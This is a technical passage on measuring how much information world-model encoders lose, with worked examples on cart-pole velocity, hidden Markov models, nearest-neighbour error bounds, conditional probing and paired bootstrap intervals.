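| Frames | Standard error of the velocity | Ceiling on R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No estimate | 0.00 |
| 2 | 35 degrees per second | 0.89 |
| 3 | 18 degrees per second | 0.97 |
| 5 | 8 degrees per second | 0.99 |

The velocity of a real pole changes during the window, so older frames help less than the table suggests.

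A network that receives three frames also has more inputs than one that receives a single frame. To control for this, the experimenter can train the same network on three copies of the newest frame, which keeps the architecture and input size but removes the motion. If the network succeeds only with three different frames, the improvement must come from information in the older frames.

### States that look the same

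Proving that an observation lacks the information requires knowing how the observation is produced. With a simulator, the experimenter can set up two states that differ in the target and render both. If the images are identical, no predictor can get the target right for both states. Zhang and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they rendered pairs of states with equal positions and opposite velocities.

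The two histories must match in everything the encoder receives. If it receives three frames and two past actions, the histories must agree in all five, and a pole swinging left will normally leave different earlier frames from one swinging right. The experimenter should compare the images after any resizing or compression, because these steps can erase small differences.

Two states with identical observations but different targets show that the observation doesn't determine the target, but how much information is missing depends on how often each state occurs. Suppose an image shows the pole at ten degrees, and its velocity could be +v or −v. If both are equally common, the best guess about the direction is wrong half the time, and the lowest mean squared error for the velocity is v². If the velocity is +v in 90% of cases, the best guess about the direction is wrong 10% of the time, and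 the best estimate of the velocity is 0.8v, with a mean squared error of 0.36v².

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, built such pairs into a simulation. A vehicle heats up while it is on a hot disc, and heat above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as unsafe. In colour images, the vehicle looks the same at every heat while it is on the disc, and burns become visible only after it leaves. A controller based on a world model trained on these images kept the vehicle on the disc, where the images showed no damage. When the world model also received infrared images, which show the heat directly, the controller drove the vehicle off in time.

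### Targets with a known posterior

If the experimenter knows the random process behind the data, R*(X) can sometimes be calculated exactly. The standard example is a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random from step to step and each step produces a symbol that depends on the state. The best prediction of the state comes from its posterior, the probability of each state given all the symbols so far. The forward algorithm updates this posterior at each step:

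b_t(s) ∝ P(o_t | s) × Σ P(s | s′) b_{t−1}(s′)

Here b_t(s) is the probability of state s after t symbols, o_t is the newest symbol, and the sum runs over all previous states s′. The sum updates the old probabilities to account for one random change of state. The first factor then weights each state by how likely it makes the new symbol, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the hidden state is the direction of the swing, left or right, which stays the same from one step to the next with probability 0.9. A sensor reports it correctly 80% of the time. After one reading of "right", the probability of right is 0.80. One step later, before any new reading, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second reading of "right" would raise it to 0.92, and a reading of "left" would lower it to 0.42.

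Averaged over all outcomes, the best predictor is right 80% of the time after either one reading or two, because it should follow the newer reading when the two disagree. The second reading lowers its log loss from 0.72 bits to 0.61, so accuracy alone would miss the information in that reading. If a probe already has 80% accuracy on this problem, a larger network or more labels can't raise it.

In some problems, the ceiling is much lower. Agarwal and colleagues also used a task that reveals a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After ten pairs, the ten remaining outputs are equally likely, so no predictor can exceed 10% accuracy on the next one.

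On hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols, a transformer's predictions almost matched the exact ones. The average divergence (the extra log loss from using the network's probabilities) was 0.00011 nats. Simple feed-forward networks of matched capacity did worse by orders of magnitude. Without the exact posterior for comparison, their poor scores could have been mistaken for randomness in the data.

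*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) applied the same idea to a probe. A small transformer learned to predict symbols from two independent hidden Markov models and reached the lowest possible log loss. A linear probe then predicted the log-odds of one model's exact posterior from the transformer's activations with an R² of about 0.99. The posterior is a good target because it is a function of the observations, so its ceiling is 1. The hidden state usually has a lower ceiling, so a probe's score for it would reflect both faults in the latent and uncertainty that the observations can't resolve.

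A predictor that sees the true state is often called an oracle. In the swing example, an oracle is always right, while the best predictor that sees only the readings is right 80% of the time after two readings. Measuring a probe against the oracle would attribute to the encoder a 20-point loss that no encoder could avoid.

*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that has a language model write programs to simulate partially hidden games, and then plans with them. The paper reports two reference scores. One comes from perfect planning with the true state. The other comes from correct, hand-written programs that must infer the state from observations, using the same inference and planning methods as the system. On the harder versions of MineSweeper, these correct programs failed along with the learned ones,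 while a language model that could see the mine layout did better. The learned programs' failure there is therefore not evidence that they describe the game badly.

On a block-stacking game, the learned programs scored 0.16 and the correct ones 0.26, so 0.26 is a fairer standard than the score of an agent that sees every block. Better methods could still raise it, because the inference and planning are approximate.

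Camera images rarely allow an exact calculation. With a simulator, the experimenter can approximate one by generating many candidate histories, weighting each by how well its rendered frames match the observed ones, and measuring the weighted spread of their velocities.

### Nearest-neighbour bounds

Without a simulator or a known process, the experimenter can estimate the lowest possible error from labelled data. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) studies the rule that gives a new observation the label of the closest labelled one. With unlimited data, this rule's error is at most twice the lowest error any rule can reach (summarised in Cover, 1982, *This Week's Citation Classic*).

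For two classes, such as left and right, let e be the probability of the less likely class at a given observation. The best predictor is wrong there with probability e. With a very large sample, the nearest neighbour is practically at the same point, so its label behaves like a second, independent draw from the same probabilities. The two labels differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If R* is the average of e over all observations, the average r of this quantity satisfies

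r ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

because the average of e² is at least the square of the average of e. Solving for R* gives

R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If r is 0.18, the square root is √0.64 = 0.8 and the bound is 0.10. R* also can't exceed r, because the nearest-neighbour rule is a predictor. The lowest possible error therefore lies between 0.10 and 0.18, and no network of any size could predict the direction with more than 90% accuracy.

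*Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a study of defences against website fingerprinting, uses the version for L classes:

R* ≥ ((L − 1)/L) × (1 − √(1 − L r/(L − 1)))

With ten classes and the same r, the bound is 0.095. For a continuous target such as velocity, the experimenter first has to divide the range into classes.

Sampling error in r carries over to the bound. If 400 independent test cases give an r of 0.18, the 95% interval is roughly 0.14 to 0.22, and the bound ranges from 0.08 to 0.12.

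A more serious problem is that r is the error with unlimited labels, while an experiment measures the error with n labels. When labels are sparse, the nearest neighbour may be far away and its label may have little to do with the new observation. This normally raises the measured error, and the formula counts the excess as information missing from the observation. Suppose the image determines the direction perfectly, so R* is 0, but the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong 32% of the time because the sample is small. The formula then gives a lowest possible error of 0.20. In the worst case, the neighbour is no better than a random image, r is 0.5 for balanced classes, and the formula gives 0.5, which would wrongly imply that the image holds no information about the direction.

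For finite samples, *Risk Analysis for Nearest-Neighbor* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2024) bounds the expected error by 2R* plus a term that vanishes as the sample grows. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* (Drakopoulos) gives a similar result, in which the added term depends on the particular sample and on how smoothly the class probabilities vary.

*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) shows that the extra term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(D + 1)), where D is the doubling dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the observations vary. Halving the term takes 8 times as many labels when D = 2, and 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, times as many when D = 32. Some distributions keep the error above a fixed level until the sample size is exponential in D, so the slow rate isn't just an artefact of the proof. If the classes don't overlap, the error falls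 much faster, roughly as 1/n, but only once the sample size has passed a threshold that is also exponential in D.

The number of pixels matters less than the number of ways the images vary. Still images of the cart and pole change only with position and angle, so a few thousand labels may be enough even though each image contains 12,288 numbers. A moving background would add many dimensions and could make the bound useless.

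Plotting the nearest-neighbour error against the number of labels helps check the bound. If the error is still falling, the bound is too high. A flat curve suggests that the error has converged, but it can mislead in high dimensions, where a tenfold increase in labels may change the error too little to notice.

Shortening the observation to 32 coordinates first doesn't solve the problem, because the formula then bounds R*(U) instead of R*(X).

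### Velocity in three world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider changed what the observation held and then retrained their models. Besides LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, they tested DreamerV3, which learns partly by reconstructing images and carries a memory from step to step. They trained each model with four random seeds in the main experiments, but used three for LeWorldModel in the cart and pole velocity experiment. They trained non-linear probes on 80% of 1,000 episodes and tested them on the other 20%.

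In one condition, the models received the true velocities of the cart and pole along with the images. A small network turned the two velocities into 16 numbers, and another layer merged these with the image features without lengthening the latent. The figures below give the probes' velocity error as a percentage of the shuffled-target control's error.

| Input to the world model | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
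|---|---|---|---|
| True state, no images | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Three frames (for DreamerV3, one frame and its memory) | 9.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| The same, with velocity supplied | 8.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| One frame | Not run | 130.6 | 130.4 |
| One frame, with velocity supplied | Not run | 1.8 | 1.3 |

For TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, the last two rows show that supplying the velocity lowers the error from about 130% to below 2%. The latents can therefore hold the velocity and the probes can read it, so the failure with one frame must come from the lack of velocity information in that frame.

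Overfitting probably explains the errors above 100%, and the control was less able to overfit. It received the five numbers of the true state, while the probes on latents received at least 192 numbers. With the same hidden layers, the control has about 9,100 parameters and a probe on a single LeWorldModel latent has about 33,000, so 100% isn't the exact score a capacity-matched probe would get without information.

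An error of about 10 or 11% with three frames proves that the frames hold much of the velocity information. It is less clear why the error doesn't fall to 1 or 2%. Supplying the velocity gives the model an oracle input, so the remaining gap of about 9 points could come from limits on the information in three frames or from losses in the encoder.

Image resolution is probably not the main limit, because LeWorldModel received images of 224 by 224 pixels and did only slightly better than TD-MPC2 with 64 by 64. But the two models differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to train a large network to predict velocity directly from the same three frames. If its error were 2%, the frames would contain nearly all the information about velocity, and the problem would be in the encoders or in how they store it.

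DreamerV3 is a clearer case of failure after the observation. When the model was given the velocity, its input contained the target exactly and R*(X) was zero, but the error only fell from 9.5% to 8.1%. Missing information can't explain any of the remaining error. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the model's design may be partly responsible, since the velocity reaches the part that interprets new observations but not the part that predicts ahead.

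None of this was visible in the task scores. LeWorldModel's reward stayed between 151 and 195 in all four image conditions, compared with 757 when it learned from the true state.

The invertible mixing experiment replaced the images with invertibly scrambled versions of the true state, so no information was missing. The scrambling network had up to three layers, each an invertible linear map, with a leaky ReLU (a simple non-linear function) between layers. LeWorldModel solved the task with one layer, where the scrambling is linear, but failed with two and three layers, where it is non-linear.

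With two layers, the probes still read position almost perfectly, so the latent had kept nearly all of it. The model failed mostly at prediction, since its forecasts soon drifted from the true trajectory. The mixing experiment therefore isolates the difficulty of learning from awkward coordinates, and shows that a world model can fail even when the observation holds the complete state and the latent holds most of it.

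Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a separate encoder from scratch for each condition, so the encoder that received the velocity has different weights and arranges its latent differently from the one that didn't. Their results therefore describe what a training method produces from a given input, but can't show what one particular encoder has lost. To test an encoder that is already trained, the experimenter has to keep its weights fixed, run the presence and absence tests on its own observations, and probe its own latents.

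### Overheating wax and colour images

Kim and colleagues also used a real robot to test whether colour images reveal overheating. The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. It carried a colour camera and an infrared camera. A frame counted as unsafe if the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded a threshold.

To measure how much each camera reveals about the safety label, they froze the world model's trained encoder and trained a linear probe to predict the label from the encoded image. They subtracted the probe's log loss from the label's entropy H(Y) and divided the result by H(Y). The true value of this normalised information is 0 if the image holds no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. The table also gives the results for the simulated vehicle on the hot disc.

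| Images | Wax: normalised information | Wax: accuracy | Vehicle: normalised information | Vehicle: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.182 | 0.864 |
| Infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.909 | 0.982 |
| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.903 | 0.981 |

Accuracy overstates how informative the colour images are, because a probe can score well by favouring the more common label. On the wax task, the colour probe's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on safe frames and its accuracy on unsafe ones, was only 0.626, compared with 0.5 for a constant guess.

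Kim and colleagues describe the problem as an estimation gap, in which the observations aren't sufficient to tell whether the wax is overheating. That is physically plausible, since colour shows temperature only indirectly, for example when part of the wax has visibly melted. But the measurement passes through the encoder and the probe:

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's log loss)

The first step loses whatever the encoder dropped, and the second loses whatever the linear probe couldn't read or learn. Apart from sampling error, 0.221 is therefore a lower bound on what the colour images hold. The true value could be 0.3 or 0.9, so the low figure alone doesn't show that the camera failed to capture the information.

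The infrared results show how far the estimate can fall below the true value. The safety label is calculated from the infrared image, so the true normalised information should be 1 or very close to it, but the estimate was 0.801. In the simulation, adding colour images to infrared ones lowered the estimate from 0.909 to 0.903, even though extra input can't remove information. The shortfall could well be larger for colour images than for infrared, because signs of melting are probably harder for a linear probe to read than overall brightness.

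Sampling error is also a concern, because the wax task had only 32 trajectories for training the probe, four for calibrating its probabilities, and four for testing it. The probe also received one encoded image at a time. A video could show how long the pan has been on the hotplate even if no single frame does, and that duration is useful evidence about the pan's temperature.

One further result weakly supports the camera explanation. As part of a repair, Kim and colleagues trained a second encoder that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Training strongly rewarded this encoder for keeping any visible sign of heat, yet its normalised information was only 0.15. With so few test trajectories, the difference between 0.15 and 0.221 may be noise.

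The missing experiment is to train a large network end to end to predict the safety label from the colour images. It could be trained on the 180 trajectories used for the world model, which have the same automatic labels, and tested on the other 40. If it reached a normalised information of 0.7, the colour images would clearly hold the information, and the problem would be the encoder or the linear probe. Training a second version on short colour videos would show whether the history of the pan adds information.

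If the network stayed near 0.2 on colour images but came close to 1 on infrared ones, the camera would be the likely cause. The experimenter could then look for direct evidence that the colour images lack the information. Because every colour image in the dataset has an infrared partner, the experimenter could search for pairs of colour images that look almost the same although one shows safe wax and the other overheated wax. A more controlled test would be to photograph the same pan in the same position many times at 70°C and at 74°C, then check whether any predictor can tell the two sets of colour images apart.

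## Attributing the gap

The wax study had a linear probe's score on the latent but no score from a strong network on the colour images. Working out how much of a probe's failure comes from the observation, the encoder and the probe takes five runs on the same episodes.

| Run | Input | Probe | What the score gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full observation | Strong, meaning the best network the experimenter can train | A minimum for what the observation holds |
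| B | Reduced observation | Matched | What this probe gets from d numbers that another method produced |
| C | Latent | Matched | What the same probe gets from the encoder's d numbers |
| D | Latent | Strong | A minimum for what the latent holds |
| E | Latent, with shuffled targets | Matched | The score without real information |

On fresh data, run E should have an R² at or slightly below zero. With 32 coordinates and 1,000 independent labels, the least-squares formula gives about −0.03. If E's R² is clearly positive, something is wrong with the evaluation, and the other four scores mean little until the experimenter finds the fault. Strong probes overfit differently, so A and D need shuffled controls too.

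When E is near zero, the other scores permit these conclusions:

| A | B | C | D | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The latent holds the target, and the matched probe can read it |
| High | High | Low | High | The latent holds the target in a form the matched probe can't read or can't learn from these labels |
| High | High | Low | Low | The encoder probably lost the target, although d numbers can carry it |
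| High | Low | Low | Low | The encoder probably lost the target, and the reduction dropped or hid it as well |
| High | Low | Low | High | The latent holds the target, but both short vectors are hard for the matched probe to read |
| High | Low | High | High | The encoder made the target easier to read than the reduction did |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Nothing shows that the observation holds the target, which doesn't prove that it is absent |
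| Low | Any | Any | High | Run A failed, or the encoder received something that A's input left out |

When A is high and the other three scores are low, the matched comparison alone doesn't reveal the loss. B and C are about equal, so an experimenter who ran only those two would report that the encoder did as well as the alternative. This can easily happen when PCA is the reduction and the encoder learned by reconstructing images, because both tend to drop small motions.

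The last row follows from the data-processing inequality, which makes D's score a lower bound on what the observation holds too. If D scores higher than A, the experimenter should use D's score for both.

Published comparisons often lack run A. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, a training method that pulls together the latents of two related views while keeping the distribution of latents Gaussian. The paper reports probes of 64-dimensional latents of ImageNet photographs for properties such as pose and background. Averaged over the nine properties with enough data, linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.677 on LeJEPA's latents, 0.533 on a random linear projection of the pixels to 64 dimensions, and 0.545 on the latents of an untrained copy of the network (chance is 0.5). Over all 17 properties, replacing the linear probe with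 one that had a single hidden layer raised LeJEPA's score only from 0.663 to 0.684.

C is therefore well above B, and D, which uses a fairly modest probe, is only slightly above C. This is good evidence that training made the properties easier to read. It doesn't show whether the encoder lost anything, because a strong network on the full photographs might reach 0.70 or 0.95.

### What B minus C contains

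For a target with variance 1, R² is 1 minus the squared-error risk. Applying the four-part sum to both inputs and subtracting gives

B − C = [R*(Z) − R*(U)]
 + [(R_F(Z) − R*(Z)) − (R_F(U) − R*(U))]
 + [(R_F,n(Z) − R_F(Z)) − (R_F,n(U) − R_F(U))]

The top line is the difference in ceilings, which equals the encoder's loss minus the reduction's loss. The middle line is the difference in readability, meaning how much more the probe class fails to extract from Z than from U. The bottom line is the difference in estimation error due to limited labels, which is the only part that matching is meant to cancel.

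Matching nearly equalizes estimation error for linear probes. If B is 0.35 and C is 0.20 (both invented), with 32 coordinates and 1,000 independent labels, the risks are 0.65 and 0.80, and the formula attributes 0.021 and 0.026 of them to limited labels. Estimation error therefore explains about 0.005 of the 0.15 gap. The rest is a mixture of ceilings and readability, which matching cannot separate.

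The probe's training score gives a rough check on estimation error without the formula. For a probe that minimises its training loss without a penalty, the average training risk on independent examples is at most R_F, and the average risk on fresh data is at least R_F. In this example, C's training R² would be about 0.25 and its fresh R² is 0.20, so limited labels lower the probe's fresh R² by at most about 0.05.

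### A worked example

Add two strong probes to the same invented case:

- A, strong probe on the observation: 0.90
- B, matched probe on the reduced observation: 0.35
- C, matched probe on the latent: 0.20
- D, strong probe on the latent: 0.55

The matched probe on the latent leaves 0.80 of the target's variance unexplained. D recovers 0.35 of this from the same latent, so, apart from sampling error, at least that much is present and C's probe failed to extract it. The further 0.35 difference between D and A is the estimate of lost information. A doesn't recover the remaining 0.10, either because the observation doesn't contain it or because A's network missed it.

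If the estimate is right, the gap of 0.15 between B and C understates the loss. A is 0.55 above B, so the reduction dropped or obscured most of what the observation holds, and matching B would be little evidence that the encoder kept it. A supervised reduction would be a better choice here.

How far can we trust A − D? Write c(X) and c(Z) for the ceilings on R² from the observation and the latent, and s_X and s_Z for the amounts by which the two strong probes fall short of them. Then

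loss = c(X) − c(Z) = (A + s_X) − (D + s_Z) = (A − D) + s_X − s_Z

Both shortfalls are zero or positive, and nobody knows either one. A and D are each lower bounds on a ceiling, but their difference is a bound on nothing. If A's network falls further short, A − D is too small, and if D's does, it is too large. All of these cases agree with the measured scores:

| Ceiling from the observation | Ceiling from the latent | True loss | What happened |
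|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | D's network missed much of what the latent holds |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | Both networks reached their ceilings |
| 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A's network missed the last 0.10 |

The loss is at most 1 − D, or 0.45, since R² can't exceed 1. If the ceiling from the observation is known to be 0.92, for example from an exact posterior, the loss is at most 0.37. A lower limit on the loss would require an upper limit on what the latent holds, and no probe can supply that. The experimenter would need another method, such as showing that states with different targets share the same latent.

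The experimenter can make A − D more believable by giving both networks more labels and capacity until their scores stop rising. A's shortfall may well be larger, because its network has the harder task of starting from pixels. D's can be larger instead if the encoder stores the target in tiny or tangled differences.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting C from B compares totals, which is misleading if U and Z hold different parts of the target. Suppose the target is the sum of two independent quantities with equal variance, and Z holds only one and U only the other. Both probes then have an R² of 0.5, so B − C is zero even though the encoder lost half of the target's variance.

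Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a test for this situation. Their example is a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Since most words aren't ambiguous, such a representation scores worse than a plain word vector, and subtraction gives it no credit for what it adds. They instead train one probe on the baseline joined to the representation, and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros:

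gain = score([baseline; representation]) − score([baseline; 0])

If the score is negative log loss, the gain estimates conditional V-information, the usable information the representation adds to the baseline.

For testing an encoder, the latent takes the place of the baseline and the reduced observation is what the experimenter adds:

gain = score([Z; U]) − score([Z; 0])

In the example with two quantities, the probe on Z and U together has an R² of 1, so the gain is 0.5, equal to the loss. The test can work even when U is useless by itself. Suppose the only useful coordinate of Z is the sum of the pole's velocity and the brightness of a flickering lamp, which have equal variance, so C is 0.5. If U holds the brightness and nothing about the velocity, B is 0, and subtracting the scores makes the encoder look far better than the reduction. But a probe on both Z and U can subtract the brightness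 and recover the velocity exactly, which again gives a gain of 0.5.

Because U comes entirely from the observation, a gain on fresh data shows that the observation holds usable information that the latent did not supply to this probe class. The gain doesn't prove that the encoder lost this information, because the latent may hold it in a form the probe can't use. Repeating the test with strong probes helps distinguish the two cases. For ideal probes, the gain is c(Z, U) − c(Z), where c(Z, U) is the ceiling from both inputs together. Since Z and U are both functions of the observation, c(Z, U) is at most c(X), so the ideal gain can't exceed the encoder's loss, c(X) − c(Z).

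The absence of a gain is weak evidence that the encoder lost nothing. The reduction may have dropped the same information as the encoder. If U held the colour of the wall instead of the lamp's brightness, the gain would be zero and the loss would still be 0.5. The probe class may also be unable to combine the two inputs, or the added error from fitting extra coordinates may cancel a small improvement.

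The drop in R² from fitting extra weights depends on the padding. Hewitt and colleagues note that any constant can replace the zeros, or that one can train on the baseline alone. A linear probe learns nothing from a constant, so it effectively fits 32 weights with padding and 64 with U. In the worked example with 1,000 labels, a U made of pure noise would lower R² by about 0.03. To make the drop equal for both probes, the experimenter can pad with the rows of U shuffled across episodes, which gives the padding a realistic spread but no connection to the target.

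Shuffled padding has the opposite fault and can show a gain when U adds nothing. If U repeats Z, the probe on [Z; U] has only 32 independent directions to fit, while the probe on [Z; shuffled U] has 64, which produces a false gain of about 0.03 for the repeated input. A gain over both kinds of padding is therefore more convincing than a gain over only one.

The original experiments used linear probes on two older language models, with each model's word-embedding layer as the baseline. In ELMo, a 2018 model with two layers above the embeddings, plain subtraction gave the first layer a 0.20-bit advantage over the embeddings for coarse parts of speech, and the second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so the apparent decline between the layers was half as large. For the grammatical relation between words, the decline was 0.18 bits with subtraction and 0.13 with conditional probing.

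In the twelve-layer RoBERTa model, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information that decays is mainly what was already available from the embeddings, while the rest persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

For sentiment at ELMo's first layer, the conditional result was 0.17 bits and the subtraction gave 0.18. Extra input never hurts an ideal probe, so ideal probes would give a conditional result at least as high as the subtraction. The 0.01-bit difference must come from imperfect training, limited data or rounding, and it gives a sense of the estimation error.

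### Loss that the dimension forces

Once the experimenter has good evidence of loss, it helps to know whether a latent of this size could have avoided it. For a single numerical target under squared error, it always could, because the encoder could store the best prediction of the target in one coordinate. A small d forces loss only when the latent has to carry several quantities.

Averaged over those quantities, the loss splits into two parts:

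average loss = (average loss of the best possible encoder with d outputs) + (what the encoder under test loses beyond that)

"Best possible" is only defined for a given probe class and precision, since a single number with unlimited precision can encode any number of others. For linear probes, the limit can be calculated exactly. Suppose the world has N independent factors, each with variance 1, and the latent has M coordinates, with M < N. A linear probe's predictions span at most M dimensions, so they leave at least N − M of the total variance N unexplained. The average R² over the factors therefore can't exceed M/N for any encoder.

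An experiment by Klindt and colleagues comes very close to this limit. They drew eight independent Gaussian factors, scrambled them with an invertible non-linear network, and trained LeJEPA encoders with different numbers of outputs on the scrambled data. They then used linear regression to recover the factors from each latent. The observation held every factor, so none of the shortfall was due to missing information. The last two columns split the shortfall according to the M/N limit.

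| Outputs M | Recovery (R², mean of five seeds) | Forced by dimension | Added by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.242 | 0.750 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.740 | 0.250 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| 32 | 0.949 | 0.000 | 0.051 |

With two, four or six outputs, almost all of the shortfall is due to the dimension. With eight or 16, the dimension causes none of it, and training adds only about 0.01. With 32, the dimension is more than sufficient, but some training runs still lost a factor, so the larger shortfall comes from training. The "added by training" column can include information that the encoder kept but the linear readout could not recover, as well as information that was lost.

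When the encoders had only M outputs, too few for all eight factors, they kept M factors well and the others poorly. With four outputs and an average R² of 0.5, a particular target such as velocity could therefore be preserved almost perfectly or almost entirely lost. Klindt and colleagues leave open which factors an encoder will keep.

They also found a way to estimate N without knowing the factors. The participation ratio of a latent is (Σeᵢ)²/Σeᵢ², where eᵢ are the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, and it equals the number of coordinates when all directions have equal variance. In their tests it equalled M when M was at most N and fell below M when M was larger. With M = 12 outputs and N = 8 factors, it was 7.99. This works because LeJEPA's training pushes every output towards the same variance, so it may fail for other encoders.

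An encoder can lose a lot of information even when its output has enough dimensions to hold it. In another experiment, an encoder with two outputs was trained on images of a robot arm with two joints. When it was trained on random Gaussian poses that changed slightly between views, linear regression recovered the joint angles with an R² of up to 0.95. When the same type of encoder was trained on neighbouring frames from a trained controller's movements, R² was 0.71 for the shoulder and −0.03 for the wrist. Training on frames eight steps apart raised these to 0.80 and 0.78.

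All the encoders had the same number of outputs, so the training data must have caused the difference. It is less clear how much of the difference is information the encoders lost. The readout was linear, so it could have missed information that was encoded nonlinearly. All the encoders were also tested on the same random poses, which would have been less like the training data of those trained on the controller's movements.

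The cart and pole has four state variables and the latent has 32 coordinates, so a missing velocity would be due to training rather than the size of the latent. In a scene with 40 independent moving objects and four variables each, the limit for linear readout would average 32/160, or 0.2. The experimenter can test whether the latent is too small by retraining the encoder with twice as many outputs and checking whether the target reappears.

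Probes also need more labeled examples to train well on larger latents. Dubois and colleagues compared latents of 1,536 and 384 numbers from the same image encoder. Using the smaller latent lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 77.0% when the probe was trained with all the ImageNet labels, but raised it from 49.6% to 57.9% with three examples per class. A change in score between two latent sizes is therefore evidence about what the encoder lost only if labels are plentiful.

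### Two published decompositions

The risk decomposition by Dubois and colleagues splits a linear probe's error without training any further encoder of the kind under test. It uses four measurements, which differ mainly in the images on which the probe is trained and tested:

| Measurement | Encoder | Images for training the probe | Images for testing the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under test | All training images | Test images |
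| 2 | Under test | Most training images | The remaining training images |
| 3 | Under test | All training images | The same images |
| 4 | Same architecture, trained on the labels | All training images | The same images |

The encoder has seen all the training images. Error 1 minus error 2 therefore estimates the error due to the encoder's limited training data, and error 2 minus error 3 estimates the error due to the probe's limited labels. Error 3 minus error 4 is the "usability" error, and error 4 estimates the error due to the architecture's limits.

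The usability error alone can't identify lost information, because it would be high both for an encoder that dropped the target and for one that stored it in a form linear probes can't decode. Run D separates these two cases. The distinction matters less for the decomposition's original purpose, which was to explain and improve the scores of linear probes.

It does include the error from the encoder's own limited training, which runs A to E leave out. An encoder may keep velocity in the episodes it trained on but lose it in new ones. The experimenter can check by testing run C on held-out frames from both kinds of episode. Dubois and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that its estimators need the probe's training data to be a subset of the encoder's. This condition is often easy to meet for world models, because a simulator that supplied the encoder's training episodes can usually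 label them too.

Kühmichel, Radev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Simulation-Based Inference in Latent Spaces*, give a decomposition in which some of the terms have exact values. Their problem is to infer a long list of unknowns θ from data x. An encoder compresses θ to a short code, a network learns to infer the code from x, and a decoder expands the code again. The total error is at most the sum of a posterior term (the inference network's error), a code term and a decoder term, where

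code term = I(θ; x) − I(code; x)

This has the same form as lost information under log loss. Mutual information is symmetric, so θ can take the place of the observation and x the place of the target. The correspondence is only formal, because the encoder here compresses the unknowns, not the data.

In one task, θ is the 2,080 entries of a covariance matrix that depends on only eight independent scales. The data carry 7.58 nats of information about θ, and the best linear code with 16 numbers loses none of it. Eight was also the critical code size in the experiments, where inference quality fell quickly with codes of fewer than eight numbers.

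Kühmichel and colleagues knew I(θ; x) exactly in two tasks, but they could not calculate the code term, I(code; x), for the trained encoders. That term is the difference between two entropies, H(code) − H(code | x), and they had only upper bounds on both. They warn that the difference of two upper bounds is neither a lower bound nor a tight estimate. In a task with random fields, that difference exceeded the 4.45 nats the data carried in total, although the code cannot keep more information than the data carried. A − D has the same weakness because A and D are both lower bounds.

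A task with known information lets an experimenter test the diagnosis before using it on images. The eight scales are independent and identically distributed, so each accounts for 7.58/8, or about 0.95 nats. If the probes are strong, predict x and are scored in nats, A − D should be near 0 for a code that keeps all eight scales and near 0.95 for a code that omits one. Any deviation from these values shows how much error the probes contribute.

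Kühmichel and colleagues also located a fault by testing one stage at a time. In the random-field task, a classifier could always tell real fields from the final samples, and from real fields that had only passed through the encoder and decoder. When it compared codes, it did no better than chance. The inference network was evidently good, and the detectable error came from the encoder and decoder, which had removed most of the fine detail, although the affected frequencies held only 0.2% of the variance.

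### Uncertainty in a difference

Every conclusion here rests on a difference between two scores, so the experimenter needs an uncertainty for the difference itself. Separate error bars for B and C are a poor substitute, because both probes face the same test episodes and tend to do badly on the same difficult ones. The standard error of the difference is

SE(B − C) = √(SE_B² + SE_C² − 2ρ × SE_B × SE_C)

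where ρ is the correlation between the errors of the two scores. If both standard errors are 0.04 and ρ is 0.8, the result is 0.025. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.057. For a measured gap of 0.06, the 95% interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.11 in the paired calculation and −0.05 to 0.17 in the unpaired one.

The bootstrap estimates this without a formula. The experimenter draws episodes from the test set with replacement, as many as the set contains, and calculates both R² values and their difference on that draw. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. A − D, D − C and the gain from conditional probing can use the same draws.

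The draws must consist of whole episodes because neighbouring frames have similar errors. Suppose there are 40 test episodes of 200 frames each, and the squared errors of any two frames from the same episode have a correlation of 0.3. The 8,000 frames are then equivalent to 8,000/(1 + 199 × 0.3), or about 132, independent ones. Resampling single frames would make the interval almost eight times too narrow. The interval is also unreliable if there are too few episodes. With four test trajectories, as in the wax study, only 35 different draws are possible.

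This interval accounts for variation from the choice of test episodes and treats the trained probes as fixed. Repeating the probe training with several seeds shows how much variation comes from the optimisation. For linear probes, resampling the training episodes as well takes little compute.

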